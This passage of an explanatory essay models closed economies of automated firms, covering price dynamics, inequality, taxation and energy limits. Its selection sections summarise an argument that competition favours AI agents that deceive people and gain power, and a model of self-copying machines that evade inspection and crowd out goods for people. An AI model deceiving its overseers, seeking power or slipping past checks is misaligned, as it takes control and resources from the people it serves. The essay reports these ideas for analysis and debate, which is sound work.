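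Cutting the price until everything sells passes the surplus back and forth between the companies instead of removing it. The steel company gets 120 robots, which produce 1,440 tonnes, while the robot company gets enough steel for 122.5 robots. Steel is now plentiful, so the price of a robot rises to 11.8 tonnes, and a period later robots are plentiful again. The loop still grows by 50% every two periods, because nothing stands idle. But each company's profit swings between about 2% and 47%, and if the robot company had built 130 robots, the first price would have been below its cost.

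If the company keeps the price at 9.8 and stores the extra robots, the same 20 remain unsold while the loop grows. After ten periods the company sells about 760 robots a period, so the surplus hardly matters. Cutting the price half as far works much better. The steel company buys 109 robots, and by the next period steel and robots are almost exactly in balance. The loop loses less than 1% of one period's output to the mistake. But the robot company needs a fairly good idea of the balanced price to do this, and nobody announces that price.

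The last rule makes the problem worse. The robot company sets its price so that the robots it expects to sell will cover the cost of all 120 and its usual profit. At 11.8 tonnes each, the steel company can afford only 83. In the next period the robot company has even more robots to pay for and expects fewer sales, so it charges 18.7 tonnes. A robot brings in only 12 tonnes, so the steel company stops buying. An accountant might well recommend this rule, because it makes sense for a company whose customers have no choice.

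### Why faster reactions can be worse

Dessertaine, Moran and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Equilibrium Dynamics and Excess Volatility in Firm Networks*, studied recovery in larger networks. In their model, a firm with unsold goods lowers its price and cuts output. A firm that makes a profit raises output, while competition pushes its price down. Four parameters set how strongly firms react. The network settles down for some values, but if firms react too quickly, it goes into cycles or chaos without any outside shock.

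An earlier paper, *On the emergence of scale-free production networks* (2015), also models firms that can change which inputs they use. In the model, if prices move too slowly, inventories pile up and have to adjust instead. If prices and input choices both change quickly, the network has constant shortages and inflation. Automated firms could easily have this trouble, because software can change a price every second while a new robot factory takes months to build.

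Dessertaine and colleagues also found that an economy settles more easily if goods spoil quickly, probably because old surpluses then disappear. But steel and robots, including the 20 robots in the store, last for years.

Their most important result is that when a loop only just meets the reproduction condition, its recovery time is inversely proportional to its margin above that condition, and the swings in prices and output grow with the square root of the recovery time. If the margin shrinks to a quarter, recovery takes four times as long and ordinary shocks cause swings twice as large. The two-firm loop behaves similarly if the robot company stores its surplus. The surplus shrinks to a quarter of its original share of sales in about seven periods when a robot brings in 12 tonnes, and in about 46 when it brings in 8.5.

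*The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024), a review, treats overreaction and closeness to a critical point as separate explanations for unstable economies. It also warns that economists don't agree on how to model markets that are out of balance. The model by Dessertaine and colleagues isn't a closed loop, since it includes a household that works and buys goods. People keep buying food in bad years, so a loop without households would probably fluctuate more.

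### The rule of doubling

A loop that would be stable once running might still never form, because two agents might each do better by spending only on their own products. This is the main result of *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical paper about trade among AI agents and people. In the model, the amount of money never changes. Each agent always spends a fixed fraction of its money on the other's products and the rest on its own, and cares only about its long-run benefit per period.

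Suppose agent A gets a benefit of a for every dollar it spends on itself and b for every dollar it spends on agent B. Let p be the fraction of A's money that goes to B, and q the fraction of B's money that goes to A. In the long run A holds q/(p + q) of all the money, so its benefit per period is

q × [pb + (1 − p)a] ÷ (p + q).

The easiest case is q = 1, where B spends everything on A. If A buys only from itself, all the money ends up with A, and its benefit is a. If A buys everything from B, each holds half the money, and A's benefit is b/2, so A gains from buying only if b is at least twice a. If B spends less on A, b must be even larger relative to a. The same applies to B, so neither agent buys anything unless each can at least double its benefit per dollar by buying from the other. Even when both can, not trading is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing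 its own behaviour alone.

Two further results are close to Alexander's story. In one example, an agent does best to spend all its money on a supplier that gives it a benefit of 1 per dollar instead of one that gives it 9.8, because the first supplier spends half its own money on the agent and the second only 1%. The gain is only about 1% on the paper's figures, but firms buying from their own customers is what would hold a loop together. In the other result, two powerful agents trade only with each other and two weaker agents do the same, so the weaker agents get no benefit from the powerful ones.

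The model doesn't fit the steel and robot companies very well, though. They can swap steel for robots on the spot, so neither loses money by buying. Any price between 8 and 12 tonnes leaves both better off, and neither has to double anything. The model also assumes a fixed amount of money, which doesn't hold if a bank lends more as the loop grows. Cai and colleagues leave a growing money supply to future work.

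The result about weaker agents also depends on the assumption that the benefit per dollar from each seller is fixed, so a person who is worse at everything can't compensate by charging less. In real markets such people usually find buyers, although the price may be too low to live on. In the three-agent version, a circle in which each agent buys only from the next one breaks up, because any agent can increase its share of the money from a third to a half by buying from its own customer instead. But in a real economy, a steel company that needs robots can't switch to buying machine parts just because the parts maker buys its steel.

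### Do companies that pay nobody win?

Once several loops exist, the ones that reinvest everything might crowd out the ones that pay people. This would resemble natural selection, which, as *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) explains, the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced to three conditions: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some kinds spread faster than others. Companies run by copied software could meet all three. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will favour AI agents that automate human roles, deceive people and gain power.

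Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's conditions leave out who does the selecting. People choose which AI systems to copy, much as farmers choose which animals to breed. A farmer doesn't breed from a cow that gives him no milk, however well she feeds her calves. Likewise, shareholders who can dismiss the managers needn't put up with a company that never pays them. The comparison fails when shareholders lose their votes or stop monitoring the company, and Hendrycks's argument is then much stronger.

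Whether a company pays dividends also matters less than how much its owners spend. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel apply this to people, arguing that building more machines used to correct inequality by itself, because extra machines earned less and made workers more valuable. In their view, if robots can do all the work, this correction disappears and the people who save most end up with almost everything.

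They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns after full automation, they expect the income figure to settle at around 0.95. It would keep rising if the rich saved more or earned more on their savings. The highest income figure ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

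People still own everything in this future, so there would still be human customers, though very few. A patient fund like the one for mathematics would have an advantage over any family, because families spend money and divide it among their heirs. Lawmakers would therefore have good reason to limit how long a fund may go without spending.

### Machines that make slightly too many copies

Ely and Szentes (2024) make the mathematical argument for selection in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, using a model in which mutant machines crowd out goods for people. A well-behaved machine makes one copy to replace itself, and a mutant makes slightly more than one. The supply of electricity is fixed, but people can still decide how much each machine gets.

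If buyers can see exactly what each machine is programmed to do, mutant machines sell for nothing. Firms then can't profit from giving them much electricity, so the mutants die out.

Even very good inspection doesn't stop mutant machines that make slightly too many copies. Suppose a normal machine makes one copy, and buyers measure each machine's output with an error of up to 0.1 either way, with large errors rarer than small ones (a triangular distribution). They scrap all the copies if the reading is too high to have come from a normal machine. A mutant that makes 1.05 copies fails the inspection 12.5% of the time, which leaves an average of about 0.92 surviving copies, so it dies out. One that makes 1.01 copies fails only 0.5% of the time, which leaves about 1.005, so it spreads. A small enough mutation always gains more from its extra copies than it loses from inspections.

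Once the mutants have taken over, upkeep uses up everything the machines make, as it does with Korinek's 600 machines. Machines and electricity then both have a price of zero, and no firm makes a profit.

The proof of stability doesn't depend on how quickly this happens, but the speed matters a great deal. With a measurement error of 0.1, the fastest-spreading mutants double in about 140 generations. With inspection ten times more accurate, they take about 14,000. A society that replaced its robots every year would have plenty of time to improve its inspections or change the law. The model also treats the owners of the electricity as separate people who take the price as given. If they acted together, for instance through a government, they could switch off every machine that had stopped making goods for them.

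### Courts and taxes

The steel company and the robot company could trade for years without a court, since a company that took the steel and delivered no robots would lose its only supplier. This would be harder in larger loops. A firm that has to pay for a factory two years before it opens needs to know that the builder can't keep the money without building it. Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that his automated companies might set up a rule of law among themselves to protect economic growth. He considered this perhaps the most hopeful version of the story, though he wasn't sure it would involve letting people live.

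Until then, the companies would depend on ordinary courts, which would give governments power over them. A judge could refuse to enforce the contracts of a company with no ultimate owner, or could order a company to pay its shareholders. In 1919 the Supreme Court of Michigan made the Ford Motor Company pay an extra dividend of about $19 million, after Henry Ford had decided to keep the money in the business, but it let him go ahead with his new plant. Judges usually leave investment decisions to managers, so a company with good projects could probably reinvest nearly all its profit without breaking the law.

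Taxes would work more reliably, because nobody would have to prove that the managers had done something wrong. If the loop earns 22.5% a period and the state takes 40% of the profit, the loop grows by 13.5% a period. After ten periods it is 3.5 times its original size, compared with 7.6 times without the tax. The tax doesn't stop the loop, but it gives the government a growing income to spend on people, who then become final customers again. A company that barters would also owe tax, and could pay it in goods such as steel.

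An untaxed loop in another country would be more than twice as large by then. Trammell and Patel therefore think only a global tax on capital, with much higher rates for the very rich, could prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that the argument involves several separate issues, including how fast equipment wears out, who really bears a tax and whether countries can cooperate.

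Cooperation is the hardest of these, but governments could avoid part of the problem by taxing things like ore deposits and sunny land, which can't move to a country with lower taxes as a robot factory can. This fits Korinek's view that the danger to people comes from scarce resources that nobody can make more of. He lists three possible policies: guaranteeing everyone enough income to live on, reserving some property rights for people, and steering technology in directions that help them. If the law allowed only people to own land and energy, every loop would have to pay them rent.

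A government would need to act while it was still stronger than the loop. Suppose the loop starts at 0.1% of the economy and grows by 22.5% a year, while everything else grows by 3%. It would take about 27 years to reach a tenth of the economy and another 13 to reach half. If it doubled every year, as in Binder's faster cases, it would reach a tenth in about seven years and half in just over ten, a period that might include only two or three elections. A loop that also made weapons could become hard to tax well before it was half the economy.

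### Land, energy and heat

If no government stopped the loop, waste heat eventually would. People now use roughly 20 terawatts of power, almost all of which ends up as heat, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an automated economy started from today's energy use and increased it by 22.5% a year with nuclear power, its waste heat would reach 1% of the absorbed sunlight in about 20 years, which is roughly as much extra heat as human pollution of the atmosphere traps now. After 43 years it would equal the absorbed sunlight and make the planet nearly 50°C hotter.

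Solar panels add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway, but they take up land. Panels that covered all the land on Earth and turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would supply about 5,000 terawatts. At the same growth rate, demand would reach that level in about 27 years, and long before then there would be no land left to grow food.

Leaving the Earth would postpone the limit. But even if robots spread in every direction at the speed of light, the space they could reach would grow only with the cube of time. After a thousand years it would be growing by about 0.3% a year, and the rate would keep falling.

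An economy that serves people could grow without using more energy, because people might pay more for better films or medicines. A loop that makes only machines has less room to grow this way, because a better robot is worth more to the steel company only if it helps produce more steel or costs less to run, and both improvements have physical limits.

### When growth stops

A closed loop earns a net profit only while it expands, so its profit disappears when it reaches its physical limit. In the example used to explain Kalecki's identity, firms invested 100 a year, but only 40 of that replaced worn machines. When growth stops, firms that build machines lose 60% of their sales, and they also need fewer machines themselves, so orders may fall below 40 for a while. If firms expected growth to continue, the loop could therefore break down suddenly at the limit, even with enough ore and energy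 to keep going at a constant size. Firms that anticipated the limit could slow down over several years.

A loop that survived the slowdown could continue without profit, as long as each company sold enough to cover its costs, including replacing worn machines. But the loop couldn't pay interest or dividends to anyone who saved them, because there would be no growth to invest the savings in.

Some companies might receive rent because they owned land or a source of energy that the others needed. In Korinek's model, this would be the surplus of 150 that goes to the landowner when there are 150 machines. If the landowner is a person who spends it, she is a final customer. If the landowner is a company that spends it on more machines, the surplus disappears by the time there are 600 machines. If the company saves the money and nobody borrows it, the other firms can't sell all they make, and production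 falls. The rent lasts only if someone spends it on consumption or on machines that don't pay for themselves.

Profit needs customers once an economy has stopped growing, although those customers could be machines with their own income and wants. At the speeds Binder calculates, growth on Earth might last only a few decades, but people could lose their land and their votes during that time.

Companies' need for final customers wouldn't protect people who had already lost their own customers. A company gains nothing by giving someone $60 to spend in its shop, because it gets back at most that $60. Companies as a group would make more profit if their owners consumed more, but no single company would earn more by supporting people who own nothing.
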